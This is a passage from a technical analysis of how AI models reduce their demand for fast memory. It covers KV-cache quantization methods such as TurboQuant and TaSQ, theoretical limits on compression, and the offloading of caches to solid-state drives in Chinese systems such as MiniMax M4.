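The overhead can be much larger. Calver's system stores keys in 8 bits and values in 4, which should shrink the cache by a factor of 2.7. But its scales and offsets are so fine-grained that the cache shrinks by a factor of only 1.8, to 56% of its 16-bit size. The system also keeps the 16-bit originals in ordinary memory and fetches them when its estimate of the error gets too large. This makes compression safer and still weakens a cap on HBM, but it increases total memory use.

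PackKV reduces the overhead by compressing the rounded numbers again. It stores each small group of these integers in only as many bits as the group's range requires. The order of the stored tokens doesn't change the result of attention, so PackKV can group similar tokens to narrow the ranges. PackKV reports compressing keys 2.5 times as much as earlier quantization methods did, and values 2.8 times as much, at equal accuracy.

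### How TurboQuant works

Zandieh and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed TurboQuant to work without sample data or a scale for every small group. It compresses a key or value of *d* numbers as follows:

1. The program stores the vector's length (the square root of the sum of its squares) and divides every number by it.
2. It multiplies the result by a random rotation matrix, which it reuses for every token. The rotation mixes all *d* numbers, so an outlier spreads over the whole vector. Whatever the original vector was, each number now follows almost exactly a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*.
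3. It replaces each number with the nearest of 2^b levels, where *b* is the number of bits. Because the distribution is known, the designers can calculate the best levels in advance. For *d* = 128 and 2 bits, they are about ±0.040 and ±0.133.
4. To read the entry, the program looks up the levels, reverses the rotation and multiplies by the stored length.

Storing a 16-bit length for each vector of 128 numbers adds only 0.125 bits per number. The average squared error, as a share of the vector's squared length, is 36% at 1 bit per number, 11.7% at 2 bits, 3% at 3 bits and 0.9% at 4 bits.

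These levels minimize the error in the vector, but they make attention scores too small on average. At 1 bit, scores average 2/π, or about 64%, of their true size. The full version of TurboQuant corrects this by using one bit less for the levels and using that bit for the residual, which is the difference between the original vector and the rounded one. The program multiplies the residual by a second random matrix and stores only the signs of the resulting numbers and the residual's length. It uses these to estimate how much the residual would have added to any score. The estimate is noisy but correct on average.

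The researchers tested the compressed caches on two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, the 8-billion-weight Llama model scored:

| Cache | Bits per number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 50.06 |
| KIVI | 5 | 50.16 |
| TurboQuant | 3.5 | 50.06 |
| TurboQuant | 2.5 | 49.44 |
| KIVI | 3 | 48.50 |

TurboQuant also compressed the cache entries for tokens the model generated, while KIVI left those at full precision. TurboQuant gets fractional bit widths by giving outlier channels an extra bit. In the 2.5-bit version, 32 of 128 channels get 3 bits and the other 96 get 2. That averages 2.25 bits, but storing a separate 16-bit length for each of the two groups would bring the total to the 2.5 bits the paper gives.

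### The claim of a sixfold saving

3DTested's *Google's TurboQuant reduces AI LLM cache memory capacity requirements* reported a saving of "at least six times" at 3 bits, with no loss of accuracy. But going from 16 bits to 3 saves a factor of 5.3 at most. The TurboQuant paper found no loss at 3.5 bits, a factor of 4.6. A saving above six requires the 2.5-bit version, in which the Llama model's summarization score fell from 26.55 to 24.80. The eightfold speedup in the same 3DTested report is for 4-bit keys measured against 32-bit keys, which are twice the usual size.

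All these factors also take a 16-bit cache as the baseline, although serving software already supports 8-bit caches. Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues found in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that an 8-bit cache lowered average scores on reasoning tests by at most two points, and that models kept at least 94% of their overall score on long-document retrieval. Compared with an 8-bit cache, TurboQuant shrinks the cache by a factor of 2.3 at 3.5 bits and 3.2 at 2.5 bits. A model trained with a 4-bit cache, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, would gain almost nothing from compression to 3.5 bits.

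### Disputes over novelty and the one-bit correction

vLLM's documentation describes the main part of TurboQuant, rotation followed by an optimized set of levels, as a special case of an earlier method called HIGGS. It also credits another earlier paper, *Cache Me If You Must*, with first applying the approach to KV caches. This matters for estimates of cap decay because a researcher who counts each method as a separate advance would count the same saving twice.

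Zandieh and colleagues also compared TurboQuant with RaBitQ, an earlier method for compressing search databases. On vectors of 1,536 numbers, RaBitQ took 2,268 seconds and TurboQuant took 0.0013 seconds. But they ran RaBitQ on an ordinary processor because it had no version for AI chips, so the gap is weak evidence of how the algorithms themselves compare.

The one-bit correction has performed worst. vLLM leaves it out because, according to its documentation, at least five independent groups found that it made attention less accurate. In *Ablation, Statistical Inference, and Validation for KV-Cache Compression*, D'Alberto, Sirasao and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to study why. Attention turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so errors that average zero in the scores don't average zero in the weights. If an error is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, it multiplies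 the exponential by 2.72 or 0.37, which average 1.54. Different tokens get different errors, so the model gives too much weight to some and too little to others.

They found that the correction helped keys modestly on some kinds of data and always hurt values. In Zandieh and colleagues' own measurements, the version without the correction also estimated scores better with more bits. The correction makes a single score right on average, but attention depends on the scores of many tokens being accurate relative to one another.

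### Independent tests on larger models

Kurtić, Goin and Marques, in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, tested vLLM's version on four models, the largest of which has over 200 billion weights. They included harder tests than the original paper had, among them competition maths, coding and retrieval from documents of up to 256,000 tokens. The results below are for two 30-billion-weight Qwen3 models, one tuned for ordinary instructions (retrieval) and one for reasoning:

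| Cache | Capacity gain | Retrieval score | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 45.8 | Baseline |
| 8-bit | 2 | 43.1 | Over 98% of baseline |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 2.4 | 43.0 | Over 98% of baseline |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | Up to 3.4 | 42.3 | 96% of baseline |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | Up to 3.7 | 31.2 | About 20 points lower |

The 3-bit version should have shrunk the cache by a factor of 5.3. It falls short partly because vLLM leaves the first two and last two layers uncompressed. In a 48-layer model, four layers at 16 bits and 44 at 3 bits average 4.1 bits, so the cache shrinks by a factor of 3.9 before counting metadata. ZEDEDA, which sells edge-computing software, reports a smaller shortfall in its own tests, where compression by a factor of 5.1 per layer let a chip hold 4.4 times as many tokens.

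Most of the loss comes from the keys. Reducing the keys from 4 bits to 3 while keeping the values at 4 bits lowered the retrieval score from 42.3 to 33.5. Reducing the values to 3 bits as well lowered it by only another 2.3 points.

The losses also grew with the length of the text. In retrieval tests, they occurred mainly in documents of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. In reasoning tests, the 3-bit version lost about 4 points on a relatively easy maths set and far more on the competition problems and coding tasks. Errors can build up in a long answer because the model calculates each new token's key and value from a cache that already contains rounding errors, and the program then rounds the new entries too. MiniMax-M2.7, the largest model tested, lost less, but its scores still fell by up to 8 points at 3 bits.

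These results suggest that 4 bits is about the practical limit for TurboQuant, which makes the gain over an 8-bit cache at most 1.7 times. AMD, which adapted TurboQuant to its own chips, also recommends 4-bit keys and values. Unlike the published algorithm, vLLM's version omits the one-bit correction and uses evenly spaced levels for values, so the tests don't rule out that another version does better at 3 bits.

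### Caches of about one bit

Below 2 bits per number, rounding each number separately leaves too few levels, so researchers use vector quantization, which replaces several numbers at once with an entry from a codebook. Cheong and colleagues' method, TaSQ, splits keys and values into groups of eight numbers and stores each group as a 10-bit index to one of 1,024 typical patterns. This takes 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 bits per number, plus about 0.016 bits for a scale in the keys.

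TaSQ groups key channels that vary together, so one pattern describes them well. It also gives more weight to channels where queries tend to be large, because an error there changes the attention score more. The codebooks come from sample text, but the model needs no retraining. In the reasoning and retrieval tests, TaSQ kept the first 64 and last 256 tokens at full precision.

| Model | Test | 16-bit cache | TaSQ |
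|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six general tests, average | 63.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retrieval from 64,000 tokens | 98.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Four reasoning tests, average | 67.2 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 74.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Retrieval from 64,000 tokens | 95.3 | 81.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion weights | Four reasoning tests, average | 58.2 | 55.7 |

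TaSQ scored 60.6 on the reasoning average, a large improvement on earlier 1-bit methods such as Coupled Quantization (2024), which scored 28.5. But a model that drops 18 points on competition maths isn't doing the same task equally well, so the full saving can't count towards memory efficiency.

Tests on short texts can be misleading. Cheong and colleagues adapted a rival method, NovaKV, to a similar size. With NovaKV, the Qwen model found the hidden sentence 99.8% of the time in texts of 4,000 tokens, 27.7% of the time at 8,000 and never at 16,000 or more.

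*CALFA-KV* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got closer to full accuracy by adding an idea from eviction. It compresses every token to 1.25 bits per number, then keeps 16-bit copies of the entries whose errors it estimates would hurt the model's predictions most. Each head in each layer keeps up to 56 copies, which add about 0.3 bits per number for a text of 3,000 tokens and less than 0.01 for one of 100,000. Across three models, average scores over seven benchmarks were between 0.90 and 2.01 points below those of the 16-bit cache. These averages can still hide a drop on one benchmark as large as the one TaSQ had on competition maths.

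### From a smaller cache to a more productive chip

On one Nvidia chip running a 4-billion-weight model, TaSQ increased the number of tokens that fit in the cache from 235,257 to 2,935,184, a factor of 12.5. The maximum number of simultaneous answers rose from 6 to 84. But total output rose by a factor of only 1.87, from 221 to 413 tokens per second. With TaSQ, the chip also had to look up patterns and rebuild keys before it could use them.

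TurboQuant has the same problem because the chip converts its 3-bit or 4-bit numbers back to 16 bits before doing any arithmetic. In Kurtić and colleagues' tests on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the conversion cut throughput to 66–75% of the 16-bit level. The 8-bit cache did not cause this slowdown because the chip can calculate directly with 8-bit numbers.

Compression did shorten waits once memory ran out. When the researchers sent requests to the Llama model as fast as possible, the slowest 1% of requests waited about 17 seconds for the first token with a 16-bit cache, because new requests had to queue for space. The wait fell to less than 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant and about 1.3 seconds with an 8-bit cache. An operator under a memory cap would run short of memory far more often than these researchers did, and so would benefit more from a slow but compact cache.

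Better software can recover some of the lost speed. AMD reports that its code runs TurboQuant up to 3.6 times as fast as vLLM's open-source version. PackKV unpacks numbers during the multiplication that uses them, so it doesn't have to write the unpacked numbers back to memory. In its developers' tests, multiplications with keys ran 76% faster than with standard 16-bit code, and those with values ran 172% faster, because the chip read fewer bytes. These figures are for single operations, and the speedup for a whole service is smaller.

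Low-bit caches can also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of bits. Kübler and colleagues found that on Nvidia's H100 generation, 8-bit caches cut accuracy at finding a hidden sentence in 128,000 tokens from 91% to 13%. The chips were adding up long lists of 8-bit products too imprecisely. Changing how the software added these products restored accuracy to 89% but slowed prefill for some models. When Kurtić and colleagues ran their study, vLLM's TurboQuant also didn't support models with sliding windows or hybrid attention, which already have some of the smallest caches.

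None of these experiments measured agents working for hours with tools, and the speed tests mostly used artificial requests of fixed length. In a real service, conversations vary in length, and many requests may share the same opening text. The published tests are therefore more reliable evidence of how much a chip can hold than of how much a company would gain from compression.

The weights also limit the total saving. The 128 GB card in the earlier example held 70 GB of weights and 58 users with 1 GB of cache each. With 8-bit caches, the same users need 70 + 29 = 99 GB. With 4-bit TurboQuant, which in practice shrinks the caches by a factor of 3.4, they need 87 GB. Replacing 8-bit caches with TurboQuant therefore cuts the memory for this job by only 12%, and even if the caches took no space, the weights would still need 70 GB.

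## Theoretical limits on how far memory can shrink

A developer can shrink a model's memory by storing each number in fewer bits or by storing fewer numbers. Information theory sets fairly tight limits on the bits per number but much looser limits on how many numbers a model needs, and the looser limits depend on assumptions that real text often doesn't meet.

### How much a weight can hold

N weights of b bits each have 2^(bN) possible settings, so they can represent at most 2^(bN) different bodies of knowledge. A model therefore can't store more than b bits per weight. Finding out how close trained models come to this limit requires experiments.

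Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 10 million imaginary people, choosing each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. They therefore knew that each person's biography contained 47.6 bits of information besides the name. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million weights on the biographies and worked out from the models' errors how many bits each must have stored. The best models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure fell to about 1 bit.

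In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no string helped to predict another. The better a trained model predicts a string, the fewer bits a compression program needs to store it, and the researchers counted the bits saved as memorized. As they enlarged the dataset, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training in 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored no training data.

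The two estimates probably differ because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts, though their models also had to use some of their weights to learn English sentences. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of strings that had no grammar to learn. The number also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar test, with random labels, in which another family of small transformers stored only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight. These figures are what training achieved, so a better training method could store more, up to the ceiling.

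For the 70-billion-weight example, the ceiling works out as follows:

| Bits per weight | Size | Room for 2 bits of knowledge per weight? | Room for 3.6 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 35 GB | Yes | Barely |
| 2 | 17.5 GB | Only with perfect packing | No |
| 1 | 8.75 GB | No | No |

If the model holds 2 bits of knowledge per weight, that knowledge takes up 17.5 GB, and no format can store it in less. A developer who switched from 2-bit to 1-bit weights would need at least twice as many to hold the same knowledge, so the switch would save no memory.

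Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded their trained models' weights to 8 bits without losing stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of knowledge, so the rounding method caused this loss, not the ceiling. Released 4-bit models seem to lose much less, perhaps because developers now use finer scales and train models to tolerate rounding. But these models may have lost obscure facts that the usual benchmarks don't test.

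Real models probably hold far fewer useful facts than 2 bits per weight would allow. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of worthless text into every part of useful text, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge when each fact appeared 100 times in training. Adding a label to the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Cleaner training data could therefore let models store more knowledge in the same memory.

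### Facts and skills

These ceilings apply to knowledge that a model can't derive. If a reader knows only that a university opened between 1500 and 2025, specifying the exact year takes about 9 more bits, which can't be derived from the range. Skills compress much better. A table of all products of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries of up to 20 bits, or 2.5 MB, but the rules for long multiplication fit in a few hundred bytes and also work for larger numbers. No one has derived a comparable minimum for the weights that reasoning needs.

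Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for this difference in released models by asking them about 1,400 facts of varying obscurity, such as founding years and the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.0013 a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If facts had compressed as fast as general benchmark ability, the gain would have been 0.0129 a month.

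Li is the paper's only author and works at a company, Pine AI. The sizes his test predicts can also be off by a factor of three in either direction. But the result fits the theory and means that memory efficiency depends on the task. A regulator who worries about reasoning or coding can't rely on these ceilings, because developers may keep fitting the same skill into fewer weights. Even the floor for facts applies only to total memory, so a model can keep facts out of HBM by looking them up in a database on ordinary drives.

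Mixture-of-experts models have to store all their facts too. Li found that a model's total number of weights predicted its factual recall better than its number of active weights did. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a 32-expert model of the same total size, which used 8.8% of its weights at a time. For factual knowledge, these designs therefore weaken a cap on memory bandwidth much more than a cap on memory capacity.

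### Bits per number in the cache

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory gives the fewest bits that can describe data with a given average error. For data without structure, each extra bit per number can at best halve the typical error, which divides the squared error by four. Zandieh and colleagues used the theory to prove that any method using b bits per number has, for some vectors, an expected squared error of at least 1/4^b times the vector's squared length. They also proved that TurboQuant's error is at most about 2.7 times this bound.

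| Bits per number | Lowest possible error | TurboQuant's error | Bits an ideal method would need to match TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 36% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 11.7% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3% | 2.53 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.9% | 3.40 |

A perfect successor to the 4-bit version would thus save 0.6 bits per number, or 15%. However many bits a version uses, a perfect successor could save at most about 0.72 bits per number.

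*FibQuant* (Lee and Kim, 2026) recovers part of this gap by rounding several numbers together. Rounding numbers one at a time divides the space of possible vectors into boxes, while rounding them together allows rounder cells, which cover the same space with less error. The better shape saves at most about 0.25 bits per number, and matching the cells to the data's distribution saves some more. The method also works below 1 bit per number. On GPT-2 small, it shrank the cache 34-fold while attention outputs kept a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction). Lee and Kim tested only this model and one with 1.1 billion weights, so it's unclear how much accuracy a modern model would lose on long tasks.

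Zandieh and colleagues' bound assumes that a vector may point in any direction. Real keys and values vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a method that exploits this can use fewer bits. Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, apply a classical rule called reverse water-filling. The rule picks an error level λ and gives a channel with variance σ²

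bits = ½ × log₂(σ² ÷ λ)

or no bits at all if σ² is below λ. Suppose four channels have variances of 64, 4, ¼ and ¼, and λ is ¼. They get 4, 2, 0 and 0 bits, an average of 1.5, and the ideal total squared error is 1. With equal bits for every channel, the same error would take about 3 bits per number.

Laus and colleagues first transform the keys and values so that the channels no longer vary together, then weight each channel by its effect on attention's output. In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, 5.8-fold compression, to about 2.8 bits per number, caused almost no loss. Their method treats tokens as independent, so it doesn't use the similarity between neighbouring tokens' entries.

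### Why the cache grows with the text

Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that no method can avoid a growing cache on every possible input. If a text has n tokens and each key and value has d numbers, any program that reliably approximates attention needs memory proportional to n × d bits. The proof requires d to be at least proportional to the logarithm of n. It turns attention into a device for sending messages:

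1. Alice has a table of n rows and d columns, filled with arbitrary zeros and ones. Bob wants to know one entry, but Alice doesn't know which. A classical theorem shows that any single message that lets Bob succeed reliably must be about as long as the table.
2. Alice feeds the attention program n tokens. The values are the rows of her table, and the keys are nearly perpendicular vectors that she and Bob agreed on in advance.
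3. She sends Bob the contents of the program's memory.
4. Bob enters a query that is a large multiple of the key for his row. The score for that row is far above the others, so attention gives it almost all the weight and outputs nearly the exact row.

Bob can do this for any row, so the memory must have contained the whole table. Approximating attention doesn't avoid this limit, because Bob only needs to tell zeros from ones.

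In this proof nearly all the attention falls on one token, so sparsity alone doesn't reduce the memory needed. To use less memory, a program must also identify in advance which tokens will matter. This is why sparse attention saves bandwidth but not capacity. For a sliding window of W tokens, the bound is proportional to d × W. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (2025) extends the n × d bound to a more elaborate form of attention.

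The bound concerns how memory grows, and it allows caches much smaller than today's. Alice's table has one bit for each number in the values. For 100,000 tokens in the 70-billion-weight example, the table takes about 1 GB, compared with 33 GB for the 16-bit cache.

### Recall from a fixed-size state

The same argument applies to linear attention and other designs with a fixed-size state. A state of S bits can't reproduce an arbitrary text that contains many more than S bits, whatever rule updates it. A linear-attention layer with 64 heads, each storing a 128 × 128 matrix of 16-bit numbers, has a state of 16.8 million bits. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so the layer could hold at most about a million random tokens.

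Exact recall fails much earlier because of how the layer reads its state. Ignoring the fading of old entries, the state is the sum of each value times its key. Multiplying it by the key of token i returns

valueᵢ + the sum over all other tokens j of valueⱼ × (keyⱼ · keyᵢ)

The second part is interference, which vanishes if all the keys are perpendicular, but a 128-dimensional space has only 128 perpendicular directions. With n random keys of length one, the interference is typically √(n ÷ 128) times as large as the value, so it is about as large as the value at 128 tokens and ten times as large at 12,800. Better update rules reduce the interference, but a 128 × 128 matrix still can't return more than 128 arbitrary values exactly. This helps explain why most developers keep some ordinary attention layers.

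### How real caches get below the worst case

Ordinary text is more repetitive than Alice's random table, and users ask predictable things about it. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) shows when these patterns help compression. It covers methods that keep K entries of a cache and may give each a new weight, and it assumes that attention can pick out single tokens sharply.

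When nothing is known about future queries, a method's guaranteed error can't shrink faster than that of keeping K entries at random, however redundant the cache is. If the expected queries are known, the method can preserve the aspects of the cache that those queries depend on most, and only the rest contributes to the error. Similarly, someone who has to discard half of a phone book can't choose pages that will serve every possible caller, but can easily keep enough if all the callers want plumbers.

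Practical eviction methods rely on guesses about future queries. Haverbeck and colleagues tested their own method on Qwen3-32B by cutting the cache from 130,944 entries to 6,152. The method scored 37.04%, the same as the full cache, and random sampling scored 34.26%. These scores correspond to 40 and 37 correct answers out of 108, with standard errors of about 4.6 points, so the test is too small to establish whether the method beats random sampling or matches the full cache.

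Designs such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead keep their caches small by training the model to store what it will need in fewer entries. The cache still grows with the length of the text, and developers accept that recall may not be exact. Neither bound sets a minimum number of bytes per token for a trained model.

### Recomputing a cache instead of storing it

Haris and Onak treat keys and values as arbitrary numbers, but a real model calculates them from the text. A program can therefore store only the text and recompute the cache, much as a training program recomputes activations. At 17 bits per token, a 100,000-token document takes 0.2 MB, while its cache in the 70-billion-weight example takes 33 GB.

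Rebuilding that cache requires a new prefill:

- The weights need two operations per weight per token: 2 × 70 billion × 100,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁶.
- Attention needs about 2 × width × tokens² operations per layer. With a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, that adds 1.3 × 10¹⁶.

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about 68 seconds. The operator can choose when to spend that time:

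| Method | Cache memory for this user | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cache | 33 GB all the time | None |
| Delete it between questions | 33 GB while answering, 0.2 MB otherwise | 68 seconds before each answer |
| Rebuild it for every token, one layer at a time | About 2 GB | 68 seconds per token |

The 2 GB in the last row consists of one layer's keys and values (0.4 GB) and the layer's input for every token (1.6 GB). A 500-token answer would take more than nine hours. But deleting the cache and rebuilding it may be acceptable for a user who returns after an hour, and eight chips working together could cut the wait to about 9 seconds.

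So the minimum amount of fast memory depends on how long the user will wait, and no single minimum exists for a regulator to find. As with activations, recomputation counts against a compute cap. Rebuilding the 33 GB once takes over 100 times as many operations as writing the 500-token answer. Fetching it from ordinary memory over a PCIe link would take only about 1.3 seconds, so an operator with enough ordinary memory would rarely recompute it.

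### How much is left to save

Storing numbers in fewer bits is close to the limit of how much memory it can save. If a model holds 2 bits of knowledge per weight, going below 4-bit weights can at most halve the memory they need, which would be a one-time halving of a memory cap's effect. Caches can shrink somewhat further because methods like Laus and colleagues' can exploit their structure, but today's best general-purpose rounding is already less than one bit per number from the theoretical optimum.

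No one has found a comparable floor for the number of weights a skill needs or the number of cache entries ordinary text needs. This doesn't prove that those floors are far below current levels. For caches, storing fewer numbers has saved the most memory so far. Between the largest and smallest of the designs compared earlier, it cut the cache by a factor of about 800, while lower precision cut it by a further factor of only 3.6.

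## Offloading in deployed systems when fast memory is scarce

The United States has restricted China's supply of HBM since December 2024, so the situation of Chinese developers is the closest thing to a natural experiment on a memory cap. One of their main responses is offloading, which is harder when running a model than when training one because, during decode, the chip processes too few tokens per transfer to hide the delay. Operators therefore offload data that the chip rarely reads.

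How rarely depends on the memory that receives the data. TechRadar's *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM* describes a demonstration in which Nvidia and Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, put 144 solid-state drives into a rack of 72 AI chips. Dividing each memory's capacity by its speed gives the time the rack would need to read all of it once:

| Memory in the rack | Capacity | Read speed | Time to read it all once |
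|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 0.02 seconds |
| Ordinary memory | 17 TB | 14 TB/s | 1.2 seconds |
| Solid-state drives | 1,100 TB | 1.8 TB/s | 10 minutes |

If the drives are full, the rack can read the average byte on them at most once every ten minutes. Weights that every token uses have to stay in HBM, because the chip reads them dozens of times per second. But the rack can move a user's cache to a drive while the user reads the last answer.

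### Storing caches between requests

Huawei's Unified Cache Manager software moves KV cache entries between HBM, ordinary memory and drives as needed, according to Blocks and Files' *Huawei preps AI SSD to ease GPU memory bottlenecks* (2025). Without it, the chip would have to recompute any entries it had deleted for lack of space. One of Huawei's drives reads at 6.5 GB per second, slightly slower than a comparable South Korean model.

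For the 70-billion-weight example, that drive can return the 33 GB cache of a 100,000-token document in about 5 seconds, while one chip would need 68 seconds to recompute it. The drive's advantage is much greater when the cache is smaller. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, so the drive returns the cache for the same document in 14 milliseconds. The model uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill, as MindStudio notes, so the same chip would need at least 4 seconds to recompute the cache.

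DeepSeek has stored its customers' caches on drives since August 2024 and charges less for text it finds there. MiniMax does the same with its newest model, M4. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) lists $0.80 per million tokens of new input and $0.05 per million tokens of cached input. The sixteenfold discount suggests that reusing a cache costs much less than computing it, although prices don't measure costs directly.

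Writing to the drives is a bigger problem than reading from them, because flash memory wears out. ScaleFlux (2026), which sells drives for this purpose, advertises that its product can withstand 7 to more than 10 complete rewrites a day for five years. Suppose a server processes 10,000 new tokens per second, day and night, and saves the cache for all of them:

| What the server saves | Bytes per token | Written per day | Rewrites of a 7.68 TB drive per day |
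|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-weight example, whole cache | 327,680 | 283 TB | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with window entries | 21,370 | 18.5 TB | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without window entries | 890 | 0.8 TB | 0.1 |

Window entries account for most of the second row. Besides the shared cache, each of the model's 40 layers keeps its own entries for the last 128 tokens. The next request may continue from any earlier point in the text, for example when a coding agent goes back and tries something else. To allow this, the server would have to save the window entries for every token. Each layer's entry is 512 one-byte numbers, so this takes 20,480 bytes per token.

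DeepSeek avoids this with "bounded replay", which recomputes the window entries instead of storing them. MindStudio says the program reruns the most recent window of tokens through the model when a conversation resumes. For a model with 16 billion active weights, replaying 128 tokens takes about 4 trillion operations, or 10 milliseconds on a chip that sustains 400 trillion per second. Replaying a single window is probably an approximation, because each layer's window entries depend on the window of the layer below. An exact rebuild could need up to 40 × 128 = 5,120 tokens, which would still take only 0.4 seconds.

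### Fetching data while the model writes

Offloading the cache of a conversation in progress is harder. The chip has to receive each piece of data before the calculation reaches it, so the program requests the data early, which is called prefetching. The delay disappears if

drive latency + (bytes fetched for a layer ÷ drive speed) ≤ time between request and use

Latency, the wait before the first byte arrives, is tens of microseconds for common flash memory. The drive must also be fast enough that the total bytes fetched for all layers, divided by its speed, don't exceed the time per token.

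Consider a DeepSeek-V3.2-style model with a 100,000-token document. It has 61 layers, and its sparse attention reads 2,048 selected tokens in full. At 100 tokens per second, each token takes 10 milliseconds. The table shows how long Huawei's 6.5 GB/s drive needs to supply the data for one token:

| Fetched from the drive for each new token | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The whole main cache | 7.0 GB | 1,080 ms |
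| Only the 2,048 selected tokens | 144 MB | 22 ms |
| The fifth of these that isn't already in HBM | 29 MB | 4.4 ms |
| The same with a cache a quarter of the size | 7.2 MB | 1.1 ms |

The third row assumes that four-fifths of the selected tokens were also selected recently, so they are still in HBM. In the last row, one drive can keep up with nine users. If sparse attention, the small cache or the store of recently used entries were missing, the drive would be too slow or serve very few users.

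Speed also depends on when the program requests data for each layer. A layer takes about 0.16 milliseconds to run, and the data for nine users takes another 0.16 to transfer, plus perhaps 0.05 for latency. If the program requested the data only when a layer needed it, the chip would wait 0.21 milliseconds at every layer, and each user would get about 43 tokens per second instead of 100. If the program requests the data two layers ahead, the data has 0.33 milliseconds to arrive, so the chip doesn't have to wait.

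But the program can't determine two layers ahead exactly which tokens a layer will select, because the layer's query doesn't exist yet. Each layer usually changes the current token's internal representation only a little, so a query calculated early resembles the real one and gives a good prediction. When the prediction misses an entry, the chip must either wait for it or continue without it, which may make the answer worse.

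The chip still has to keep the indexer's keys in HBM because it scans all of them for every token. For this document, the keys take up 1.6 GB and the selected entries about 0.1 GB. The user's HBM requirement therefore falls from 8.6 GB to 1.7 GB, while the total stored data stays the same. With offloading, sparse attention relieves limits on HBM capacity as well as bandwidth.

DeepSeek's Engram is a large table of learned numbers. The program calculates which rows it needs from the last few tokens of the text, rather than guessing, and can do so before the first layer starts. It needs only a few rows out of millions, so the server can keep the table in ordinary memory and send the rows while the chip computes the early layers. In DeepSeek's own test, a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed a model by less than 3%.

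DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters of lookup memory, called Engram. At 16 bits they would take up 392 GB, more than the 276 GB that the model's 552 billion other weights take up at 4 bits. Engram is a practical example of keeping facts outside HBM.

### MiniMax M4

MiniMax's M4, released on 3 December 2026, is the clearest case of a large model designed around a shortage of HBM. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that MiniMax called HBM its biggest constraint during development and designed the model to keep as little data there as possible. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights, uses 66 billion of them per token, and accepts texts of up to a million tokens. It runs on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and on the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company.

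M4 saves HBM in two ways. Its attention mechanism, MSA2, is the second version of the one in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) and needs a quarter as much cache per token. This reduces total data, so it would also weaken a cap on every kind of memory. MFlashKV moves most of the cache to solid-state drives and keeps frequently used data in HBM. It reportedly selects the blocks for each layer two layers ahead. MiniMax claims that using the drives adds no delay, according to 自由時報's *中國MiniMax推出2.74兆參數M4模型可降低對高頻寬記憶體依賴* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report.

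The claim is plausible, given the arithmetic above. Whether it holds would depend on how often the program predicts the right blocks and how many users share each drive.

MiniMax also reports that MSA2 processes input 4.48 times as fast as the first version and generates output eight times as fast. Neither figure measures how much of the gain comes from the drives. To measure that, MiniMax would have to run M4 on the same chips with and without MFlashKV.

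MFlashKV does not reduce the memory needed for the weights. At 4.25 bits each, M4's weights take up 1,456 GB. The Ascend 950DT has half as much HBM as Nvidia's GB300, or about 144 GB, so an operator needs at least 11 of these chips to hold the weights, however small the cache becomes.

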